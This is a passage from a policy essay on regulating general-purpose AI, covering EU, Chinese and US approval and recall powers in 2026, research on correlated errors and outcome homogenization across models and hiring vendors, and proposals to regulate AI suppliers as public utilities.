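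The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the maker to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also gave more enforcement work to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. These powers are closer to approval regulation than the rules for hiring tools are, because a regulator can require tests and act on the results. But the regulator can act only once a model is on the market, which is too late if the weights are already public.

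Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, later training by the original maker counts as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model takes on a maker's duties only if the modification used more than about a third of the computing power that trained the original. Few customers will reach that level, so the rule spares small firms. But removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing power than that, which makes computing power a poor guide to how much a change has altered the risk.

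### China's register of public services

China comes closer to requiring permission, at least for AI offered to the public. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation", which in practice include most public chatbots. As Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026*, providers must file the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and the generative AI service with its provincial office. An application that calls a model already on file needs only a simpler local registration.

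Companies do most of the testing themselves, using a technical standard that a national committee issued in February 2024. A company writes at least 2,000 test questions and tests the model on 1,000 of them chosen at random. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Officials review the results before the service can launch.

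A model can therefore pass after giving 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions, which would be an alarming failure rate in a fracture detector. But most of the questions are about content, starting with material that violates "core socialist values". A filing shows that officials found the model's answers politically and legally acceptable. It is much weaker evidence of whether the model would sort insurance claims correctly. Companies that use a model only internally don't have to file.

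China's register of generative AI services grew from 64 at the end of 2023 to 302 a year later, according to CAC figures reported by Cui (2025) in *China Daily*. By the end of 2025 it had 748 services, plus 435 registered applications that used models already on file, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 48 services and 46 applications followed in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. Officials in Beijing said that filing there took two months on average and that 216 models had completed it, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

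This is some evidence that checks before release need not be too slow for AI. Two months is a small delay, although the Chinese check is much narrower than a drug trial. The CAC publishes successful filings but not how many it rejected or sent back, so the register doesn't show how strict the officials are.

A company does not always have to go back to the regulator when it updates its service. Under the 2024 standard, providers are to repeat their own security assessment after an important update. Separate rules give them ten working days to amend the algorithm filing when its details change. Chinese regulators check a service carefully when it opens and leave most later checks to the company, as the EU plans to do with high-risk systems.

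### The United States pulls two models

When President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, the US government had no general system for checking AI models before release. As Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of what AI models could do in cyberattacks. Developers could then ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough to be covered, and could volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it was not intended to create a licensing requirement.

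Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and the publicly available version of that model, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. The ban was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic took both models off the market for everyone, as Lee (2026) reports in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*.

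The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). For nearly three weeks before that, anyone who had built a service on them had to use an older model or a competitor's. Even after the models returned, new guardrails on Fable 5 left some customers without part of what they had been paying for. Foreign customers had another reason to worry. Reddy connects the episode with AI sovereignty, a country's ability to rely on AI that another government can't switch off.

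This was a recall more than a refusal of approval, since Fable 5 was already on sale. Recalling a general-purpose model is more disruptive than recalling a medical device. If a fracture detector is faulty, clinics go back to reading X-rays without it. When the government pulled Fable 5 over one kind of risk, it also interrupted every harmless service that depended on the model.

The next case looked more like approval. OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, quotes the company as saying that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". RANE thought such limits could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad.

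The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Outsiders therefore can't tell what result on the classified benchmark would delay a model, or whether a company must return to the government after updating one. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* had already described a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as typical of an administration that prefers broad discretion to ordinary rulemaking.

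Approval regulation combines the power to block with published tests that companies can prepare for. The administration has the power to block, which voluntary schemes usually lack, but it has not published the tests. Without them, the power to block does little to improve what companies do beforehand. An AI company that doesn't know which result would get its model pulled has less reason to look for that result, and some reason to avoid finding it.

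Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that on 29 September the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on the safety of the most advanced models. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails. By early December, a White House body called the SI Force had given developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

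### The bills before Congress

Congress has moved quickly towards stronger proposals but has passed none of them. In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, backed the first version of the FRONTIER Act. It would have required audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with more duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It was also meant to replace differing state rules with national ones. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

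Anthropic's own draft bill leaked in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were.

Three more ambitious bills had been proposed by 4 December, when Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so a model that met the federal rules might still have to meet stricter state rules.

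Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to drug approval. A developer would need permission before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would verify its safety. The revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent verifiers, but would set no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who co-led the original version, has not formally joined the new one.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test models before the companies used them internally as well as before release, which partly deals with the risk that a model can do harm without going on sale. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against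 third parties.

The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the government's AI evaluation body, regulate how models are developed as well as clear finished ones. CAISI could limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grew, or the computing and other resources used to develop them. It could also require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated research. Because such rules apply throughout development, regulators would not have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one to apply them.

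All this would need far more staff and expertise than CAISI's present budget could pay for. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to start. If the safety standards are among the later measures, the government would spend that time much as it spent the summer of 2026, able to stop a model but without published tests for deciding when to do so.

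## Harms that testing one product at a time cannot find

Regulators in the schemes described so far examine one system at a time, such as a fracture detector, a hiring tool or a leading model. Even perfect tests of this kind would miss some harms. Systems that pass individually may all make the same mistakes about the same people. A system's effect may be too small to matter until thousands of organisations use something similar. Organisations may also come to rely on a system so heavily that withdrawing it would cause harm.

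### Ten employers and one model

Suppose 100,000 qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and every employer's software wrongly rejects 5% of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten employers reject the same person is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 10 trillion, so almost certainly none of the applicants is rejected by all ten.

Now suppose all ten employers use one model, which errs on the same people every time. All ten reject the same 5,000 applicants.

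A regulator who tested each employer's software would find a 5% error rate whether the employers' errors were independent or they all used the same model. The total number of wrong rejections would also be the same, 50,000. With independent errors, about 40,000 people receive at least one wrong rejection, and nearly all of them still have eight or nine other chances. With the shared model, 5,000 people are wrongly rejected by all ten employers and the other 95,000 by none.

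*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls this pattern "outcome homogenization" and measures it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems' errors were independent. A score of 1 means that the systems fail together no more often than chance predicts. If two employers each wrongly reject 5% of applicants and their errors are independent, both will wrongly reject the same person 0.25% of the time. If they share a model and make identical errors, both will wrongly reject the same 5% of applicants, which gives a score of 20.

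### Separate systems, shared mistakes

Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the output that most versions agreed on. The gain depends on the versions failing independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts how the Knight–Leveson experiment tested this in 1986 by having 27 programmers at two universities write the same program without contact. Their versions failed together more often than they would have if the failures were independent. People with similar training tend to misread the same instructions in the same way.

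*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) was an early mathematical treatment of the worry about shared algorithms. In its model, two firms each hire one person, and each can either rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate shared ranking. Using the shared ranking can be the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does, and still leave both with worse hires than if neither had used it. This is because the firm that hires second takes the next name on the same list, including any mistakes, whereas a separate ranking would have assessed the candidates again. Kleinberg and Raghavan also mentioned applicants who might be rejected everywhere, but their proof concerns the quality of hiring in a simplified market.

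Systems may also resemble one another because they share parts. In a 2022 experiment, Bommasani and colleagues trained models on US census records to predict things such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. Sometimes the models were trained on the same people's records, and sometimes on different people's records from the same survey. Error rates were nearly identical either way, but models that shared records generally failed the same individuals more often.

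Sharing a general-purpose model gave mixed results. In a test on photographs, models that researchers adapted from a shared model failed together less often than models they trained from scratch. The researchers suspected that the shared model's much broader training had kept it from picking up the quirks of a small dataset. A common supplier does not always make errors more alike, so someone has to measure whether it does.

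*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three commercial services for each of three tasks, across eleven datasets. The services came from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. On every dataset, all three services failed on the same items more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of voice recordings, the services had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%, and all three failed on 13% of the recordings. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been under 3%.

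The services improved between 2020 and 2022, but mostly on items that at least one competitor already got right. On average, only 10% of a service's improvement came on items that both rivals had also got wrong, although such items made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. Amazon's text service corrected 303 errors on one dataset, and none of them were errors that both rivals had also made. A regulator could therefore push every company to lower its error rate and still do little for the people all of them fail.

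Human experts share mistakes too. Toups and colleagues compared AI models with dermatologists on photographs of skin conditions and found that the doctors' results were even more uniform than the models'. But only the models were more uniform on darker skin than on lighter skin.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the published answers of 71 language models, the kind behind chatbots, to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. In a second collection, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, regardless of company. Some of this agreement may be harmless, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because some wrong answers are nearly right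 and good models may tend to choose them. Still, an employer who buys from a different supplier to get an independent opinion may get less independence as models improve.

Tests of newer models suggest the same. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models was correct on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of the agreement came from the test itself, because a few of the hardest questions referred to a document the models had not seen, and one contained a mistake.

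*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models on 568 questions. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For human forecasters, it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. The exact gap is uncertain because the human range comes from other research and some events surprise all forecasters.

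### One vendor and four million applications

The best evidence from real decisions concerns pymetrics, a company whose software judged job applicants by how they played short online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers. For each position, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job. The model then either recommended an applicant or did not, and employers rarely looked further at anyone it did not recommend.

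Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each decision had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the share would have been about 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation. One reason people were rejected everywhere more often than independent decisions would predict is that pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone for most of a year. A few employers also used identical models.

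When the researchers had pymetrics run 939 past applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant received at least 52 recommendations. But people apply to only a handful of jobs. In a simulation where applicants searched somewhat more widely than they really had, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every job below 0.1%. They would have needed 10 if the decisions had been independent.

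For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies. The rejections were distributed almost exactly as they would be if each company had decided independently. This gives only limited support to the idea that the clustering at pymetrics came from relying on one vendor, because the economists had designed their applications to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and separate employers would often reject the same weak ones even without shared software. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the pymetrics applicants were, so their study shows that rejections fell repeatedly on the same people, but not how many of those rejections were mistakes.

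### The number of jobs stays the same

Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 warning, has since argued that shared algorithms are less dangerous than many critics suppose. The ten-employer example assumes that every employer rejects anyone below a fixed standard, but Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that an employer with a vacancy usually wants to fill it. If ten firms hire in turn from one ranked list, the first takes the top candidate, the second takes the runner-up, and ten people get jobs. Ten people would also get jobs if each firm had its own list, so sharing an algorithm changes who is left out but not how many. It may also make discrimination easier to spot, because there is only one ranking to examine.

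Other work supports them on this point. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, hired applicants got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because the same people received several offers and could choose among them. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in one type of hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave.

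So the 5,000 people in the example measure who gets past screening, not extra unemployment. The objection weakens over time, though. Hedden and Raghavan consider firms that hire once, but people look for work repeatedly, and a shared model that ranks someone last this year may well rank them last next year.

The objection also depends on a fixed number of places, which many decisions don't have. When an insurer wrongly refuses the warehouse worker's claim for her broken wrist, it does not pay somebody else's claim instead. If she appeals, a reviewer who relies on the same model may repeat the mistake.

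### Small effects that add up

Some harms involve no error that a tester would count. One more paper written with AI does not damage a journal or archive, but a very large number can, which is why the preprint server arXiv limited submissions in October 2026.

Effects on opinion could build up in a similar way. Parikh and colleagues cite experiments in which writing with a biased model shifted the writers' own views, and others in which biased search suggestions shifted people's voting preferences. A shift too small to matter in one person could matter if millions of people used the same assistant before an election. But these experiments measure one task over a short time, so it is unclear whether the effects would last, fade or cancel out. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying diet by serving a single meal in a laboratory.

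To find out whether small effects build up across a whole population, researchers would have to follow people for much longer. Parikh and colleagues sketch a study that would record teenagers' chatbot use for 12 months and look for new cases of depression. One difficulty is that the chatbot itself would probably change during the year. For now, the case that small effects do build up rests mainly on argument.

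The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) separates three kinds of harm in *Beyond the individual*, using the example of a facial recognition system that works badly on people of colour. Individual harm falls on an identifiable person, such as someone the police stop because of a false match. Collective harm is the sum of those injuries across the affected group. Societal harm is damage to an interest that everyone shares, in this case living in a society that treats people equally, and it reaches people whom the system never scans. Similarly, judges who rely on software that nobody can explain weaken a justice system that matters even to people who never go to court.

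Societal harm usually comes from repetition, so it is hard to say who caused it. Smuha describes the problem at three levels. Many firms supply the parts of an AI system, many people inside an organisation shape how it uses the system, and many organisations use similar systems. Each of these firms, people and organisations contributes only a small part of the harm.

The law mostly relies on injured people to enforce their rights, and Smuha gives three reasons why that fails here. She calls the first the "knowledge gap problem". A rejected applicant usually has no reason to suspect the software, and even one who did would struggle to prove it was at fault.

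The "threshold problem" arises when each person's loss is too small to be worth pursuing. If an insurer's software underpaid 100,000 people by $40 each, the insurer would keep $4 million, and no single customer would have a good reason to sue.

In the "egocentrism problem", people consent to a practice because they expect to gain from it, and by consenting they may give up the right to challenge it. Their consent doesn't protect anyone else, because a company can use their data to profile and target people who did not consent.

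Smuha's remedies come from environmental law, where the public can act without proving personal injury. She explains well why lawsuits would not address societal harm, but she does not show how much of that harm AI has done. She concedes that damage to the rule of law is less tangible than an oil spill. It also tends to appear late, when its cause is harder to trace.

### Dependence

Customers come to depend on a new model only after a regulator has cleared it, as they build it into their work. Suppose an insurer automates its claims and lets most of its claims handlers go. Two years later, few people there remember how to sort claims by hand. If the model then fails, or a regulator orders it off the market, policyholders with valid claims have to wait. The regulator can still withdraw the model, but doing so causes more disruption as more customers come to depend on it.

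*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes the failure of one widely used model from the simultaneous failure of several similar ones. A backup model from a second supplier is good protection against an outage or a recall, since it will probably keep running, but it is poorer protection against shared mistakes, because different companies' models often choose the same wrong answer.

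Hacker and colleagues also argue that the EU's AI Act uses the wrong test for this risk. Models are classed as posing "systemic risk" mainly by the computing used to train them, so a small model deep inside a payment system or a hospital network could escape the extra duties, while a huge model that few institutions rely on would have to meet them.

Some evidence of dependence comes from hiring. Bommasani and colleagues report that by May 2023 more than 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, used one vendor, HireVue, as did eight of the ten largest US federal agencies. They warn that a long outage could delay hiring across thousands of employers, though this had not happened when they wrote. The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed that service can be lost suddenly, though it lasted under three weeks. Many firms still use AI so lightly that they could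 probably manage without it. The harm from losing a service is therefore mostly a forecast, and it will be easiest to measure once firms depend on AI so much that the harm is hard to avoid.

### What better tests could catch

A sceptic could accept all this and still say that regulators need better product tests, not a different kind of law. Some evidence supports that view, because testing each use of a product can reveal disparities that testing the whole product hides. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended Black applicants at 90% of the rate for white applicants, above the 80% that American regulators use as a warning line. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, they found significant disparities against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, which received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates.

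Testers can look for shared errors too. Kim and colleagues did so using answers that public leaderboards had already collected, and were surprised by how rarely anyone had tried. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) describes a method that needs no answer key. Tieman and Markou collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used file compression to judge how similar each pair of models was, since two texts with the same patterns compress better together than apart. Pairs with less in common were less likely to choose the same wrong answers on ten separate sets of test questions, though the relationship was modest. Groups of five models picked using this measure, with each group answering by vote, gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

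These tests cover combinations of products, but a company that applies for approval submits only one. It often has no access to its rivals' models and cannot know which of them its customers' competitors will use. That matters because two models with identical errors do little harm together if one of them has no users. Existing rules don't fill the gap. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but Kim and colleagues note that there has been little study of what happens when several firms share an algorithm.

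Finding these harms requires someone to see the decisions that many organisations make about the same people. Bommasani and colleagues could do this only because pymetrics agreed to share its records, under an arrangement that ended in December 2025. They worry that their findings will make other vendors less willing to share theirs.

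## Regulating AI as a public utility

When many services depend on one supplier, a regulator can supervise the supplier instead of each service. Public utility law does this for railways, power companies and telephone networks. The duties it imposes last as long as the company is in business, so when a product went on sale and how often the company has changed it matter much less than under approval regulation.

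### Which businesses count

American law has never settled on a checklist for what counts as a public utility. Sitaraman describes the test as one of family resemblance, and the category has included grain elevators, slaughterhouses, wharves, blacksmiths, railways, telephones and banks.

Most of these businesses supply an input to other activities, which Frischmann's definition of infrastructure also requires. Farmers, for example, paid for grain elevators because they wanted to sell grain. The businesses also tend to sell services rather than goods. A customer cannot stock up on railway journeys while they are cheap and resell them later, so a railway has more power over its customers than a brick seller does.

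Finally, public utilities usually face weak competition, and the reasons vary. One or two companies may be able to serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. The service may become more valuable as more people join it, as a telephone network does. Customers may find it too expensive to switch providers. Or companies may need to connect with one another to operate at all, as national postal services do.

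General-purpose models easily pass the first test. A model that customers use through an online connection, called an API, is also a service. An open-weight model is more like a good, because anyone who downloads the file can keep it.

In the case for regulating AI as a public utility, the disputed part is whether competition is weak. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, because training a model is expensive and each extra use is cheap. Suppose training costs $1 billion a year and running the model costs $1 per million tokens. If one company sells a million tokens a billion times a year, its average cost is $2 per million tokens. If two companies each train a model and split those sales, the average cost rises to $3.

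The argument depends on training being a large share of total cost. If running the model costs $10 per million tokens instead of $1, splitting the market raises the average cost only from $11 to $12. Vipra and Korinek wrote in 2023, before developers introduced reasoning models, which need far more computing for each answer because they work through long intermediate steps. Heavier use of such models weakens the case for natural monopoly. Even in 2023, Vipra and Korinek expected strong competition among models behind the leaders.

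### What a utility regulator can require

A duty to serve means the company must accept any customer who meets its ordinary conditions. Equal treatment means it must offer similar customers similar terms. Many utilities had to publish their prices, called tariffs, and could not charge anything else. Price control goes further, with the regulator approving or setting the price. The duty to serve needs some check on prices, since a company could otherwise shut out a customer by quoting an absurdly high price.

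Separation keeps a company out of businesses that compete with its own customers. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped American railways from carrying most goods made by companies they partly owned. A railway that also owned a mine would have had reason to delay coal from competing mines.

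Interconnection rules require competing telephone companies to connect their networks, so a customer of a small company can call a customer of a large one. Rules that let people keep their phone numbers when they switch companies have a similar effect.

Regulators may also control entry and exit. A company might need permission to build a second railway beside the first, or to close a line that towns rely on. Entry control is meant to prevent ruinous competition, in which several companies build the same expensive infrastructure and then go bankrupt. Exit control helps keep service running, as do rules on maintenance and backup capacity.

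Some of these rules help industry. Sitaraman points out that utility law also aimed to get networks built quickly and to encourage investment by the businesses that would use them. A factory owner is more willing to buy electric machinery if the power supply is reliable and its price is predictable.

### Setting a price for a million tokens

Price control is the most demanding of these tools. American regulators traditionally set prices in a rate case, in which the company opens its books and argues for the income it needs. It may recover its running costs. It may also recover the cost of its equipment, a little each year, and earn a return on the part it has not yet recovered. The formula is:

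revenue = operating costs + depreciation + allowed return × net assets

Depreciation is the share of the equipment's cost assigned to that year. Net assets are the equipment's original cost minus the depreciation so far.

A hypothetical AI company spends $1 billion a year on electricity, staff and buildings, and has bought $12 billion of chips. Its regulator allows a 9% return. It processes 10¹⁵ tokens a year, or a billion lots of a million, so every $1 billion of revenue adds $1 to the price of a million tokens. The table shows the price in the second year if the chips are assumed to be useful for six years, and if they are assumed to be useful for three.

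| Year two | Six-year chip life | Three-year chip life |
|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | $1.00 billion | $1.00 billion |
| Depreciation | $2.00 billion | $4.00 billion |
| Net assets at start of year | $10 billion | $8 billion |
| 9% return on net assets | $0.90 billion | $0.72 billion |
| Revenue needed | $3.90 billion | $5.72 billion |
| Price per million tokens | $3.90 | $5.72 |

The price is 47% higher in the second case, and the only difference is the estimate of how long the chips will be useful. Power companies have to make such estimates too, but their equipment lasts for decades. If the $12 billion had bought a power station, cutting its expected life from 40 years to 20 would raise the second-year price by only about 12%.

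Nobody knows in advance how long an AI chip will be worth using, because newer chips may be able to do the same job with much less electricity before it wears out. Amazon told investors that from 2025 it would write off some of its servers over five years instead of six, partly because of the pace of AI development.

Suppose the regulator lets a company recover the $12 billion cost of its chips evenly over six years, but the chips are obsolete after three. The company has recovered only half the cost. If the regulator makes customers pay the other $6 billion, rivals with newer chips can undercut the company, and the customers may leave. If shareholders take the loss, investors will want a higher return before they pay for the next set of chips.

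The number of tokens is also hard to predict, and regulators often leave a price in place for several years. If the company's volume doubled while its costs stayed the same, a price of $3.90 would bring in $7.8 billion, twice what the regulator meant to allow.

Tokens are a poor measure of what the customer gets. A model that charges $3.90 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens to sort an insurance claim costs the insurer 0.39 cents per claim. A model that charges $5.72 per million but uses 500 tokens costs the insurer less, about 0.29 cents per claim.

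Vipra and Korinek also raise older problems with regulating prices. The regulator may not know the company's true costs. If the allowed return is too high, the company has a reason to buy more equipment than customers need, because it earns a profit on every purchase. Political pressure for low prices can lead to too little investment or worse service. Vipra and Korinek suggest that a company could propose prices for a regulator to approve, but the regulator would still need a way to judge them. Equal treatment is easier to start with because nobody has to forecast how long a chip will last.

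### From chips to applications

Narechania and Sitaraman apply different tools to different layers of the AI stack. For chips, the immediate problem is scarcity, so they suggest requiring designers and manufacturers to treat all customers equally until supply improves. The same issue arises when cloud companies allocate the chips they have bought. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that one large cloud company had given a big AI developer, its partner, priority over a start-up for access to leading chips.

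Narechania and Sitaraman make the strongest case for regulating the cloud layer. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing, but they also design chips, sell AI models and own many of the applications that use those models. A start-up that rents computing from one of them may be paying a competitor. Narechania and Sitaraman would keep cloud companies out of the model and application layers, so that these companies sold computing much as power companies sell electricity.

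Separation is easier to enforce than equal treatment. An official only has to check whether a company is in a forbidden business. To enforce equal treatment, the official has to compare prices, speeds and waiting times, and may have to rely on complaints from customers who are afraid of annoying their supplier. But separation could break up combinations that work well. Google, for example, trains its models on chips it designed, in its own data centres. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that regulators might let chips and cloud computing stay together and separate only the layers above them.

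*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) turns this approach into a blueprint for federal legislation. The blueprint includes separation, neutrality between customers, the right to move data to another provider, limits on foreign ownership, and treatment of the cloud as critical infrastructure.

Narechania and Sitaraman propose equal access and a common API for models, so that a software company could replace one developer's model with another's without rewriting its product. They also suggest federated learning, a way to train a shared model on data that stays with each participant. Competitors would all benefit from what the model learned, which would keep the company with the most users from widening its lead. Vipra and Korinek would add duties to disclose information and meet minimum quality standards.

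Few applications look like utilities. Many companies can build a hiring tool if they have fair access to models, so rules for the lower layers should help competition among applications. Vipra and Korinek would subject applications to the same laws as people doing the same work. A law against discrimination in hiring would apply whether a recruiter or a program rejected an applicant.

Governments could also offer a service themselves, called a public option. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a public cloud to compete with private ones, and note that Japan was building a supercomputer for AI companies to use. They also propose a cooperative cloud owned by universities, non-profits and government. Either would put some pressure on private prices without a rate case. But a public scheme that simply buys computing for researchers from Amazon, Microsoft and Google would strengthen those companies,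 which is why Narechania and Sitaraman worried about the vague plans for a US national AI research resource.

### Model neutrality

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for regulating models like utilities. It adapts net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should not favour some websites over others, to companies that sell access to models.

Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose software helped programmers write code. Its default model was a version of Anthropic's Claude that Windsurf had adapted. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was ending access to certain Claude models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic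 also had a competing coding product, Claude Code. Some frustrated users left Windsurf for its competitors. OpenAI never completed the purchase.

Under the proposed law, a company selling access to a model could not discriminate unreasonably between similar customers in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions. The rule would cover the company's own products and those of firms it had invested in. The company could still sell faster service at a higher price, as long as similar customers got the same offer. It could not charge customers for switching, give its partners priority access to scarce computing power, or use confidential information from a customer's application to build a rival product. It would have to publish its prices and its reasons for refusing service.

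The rule's effect depends largely on who counts as a similar customer. Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. Anthropic could reply that a company its main rival is about to own is not like other customers. The draft leaves this question to the courts, which would have some precedents because its wording follows the US Communications Act of 1934.

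The draft also covers too much. Its definition of a foundation model, the usual term for a large general-purpose model, would include almost any machine-learning system offered online. It also sets no minimum size, so a two-person start-up would have the same duties as OpenAI. Ramzanali and Rajan present the text as a starting point, and a minimum size would be easy to add.

Security is a harder problem. The draft lets companies refuse to serve foreign adversaries and act against fraud and other illegal activity. It also protects companies that comply with a law or court order, but it is unclear whether this would cover a company responding to informal pressure, such as the pressure that led OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026. A regulator might decide that such a limit was reasonable, but the company would have to risk the regulator deciding otherwise when it released the model.

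### When a shared supplier fails

Equal access does little for a hospital when the service is down, so Vipra and Korinek want developers to report and minimize outages, as electricity companies must under binding reliability standards.

Financial regulators already supervise some technology suppliers for this reason. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, European supervisors can designate a supplier as critical based on how many important financial firms use it, what they use it for and how easily they could replace it. Supervisors can then demand information, inspect the supplier and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses to cooperate with their inquiries, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses. A supplier can reject a recommendation, but national regulators can then, as a last resort,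 order banks to stop using the service.

Supervisors published their first list of critical suppliers, naming 19 companies, on 18 November 2025. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business was AI models. Banks often buy access to models through those clouds, so the law covers some AI services indirectly. A bank that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic must manage the risk itself unless supervisors designate those companies as critical. The law's definition of a technology service is broad enough to allow this.

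Britain has a similar scheme. A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate critical suppliers, which must then test their systems, report incidents and follow other rules from the financial regulators. The rules took effect in January 2025. A year later the Treasury had not designated any, and Parliament's Treasury Committee was urging it to designate AI and cloud companies.

On the day the EU published its list, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, cut off users of both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. Cloudflare was not on the list. A firm that had bought Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost both. A month earlier, a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia had disrupted services as different as Snapchat, Lloyds Bank and the AI search engine Perplexity for much of a day.

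These failures were short, and most businesses could wait them out. Anthropic withdrew its leading models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, but it did so under a government order, so a duty of continuity on the company would not have prevented the withdrawal. Such a duty would be more useful when a developer retires an old model for commercial reasons. Like a railway closing a line, the developer would have to give notice and perhaps keep the old version running until customers had tested a replacement.

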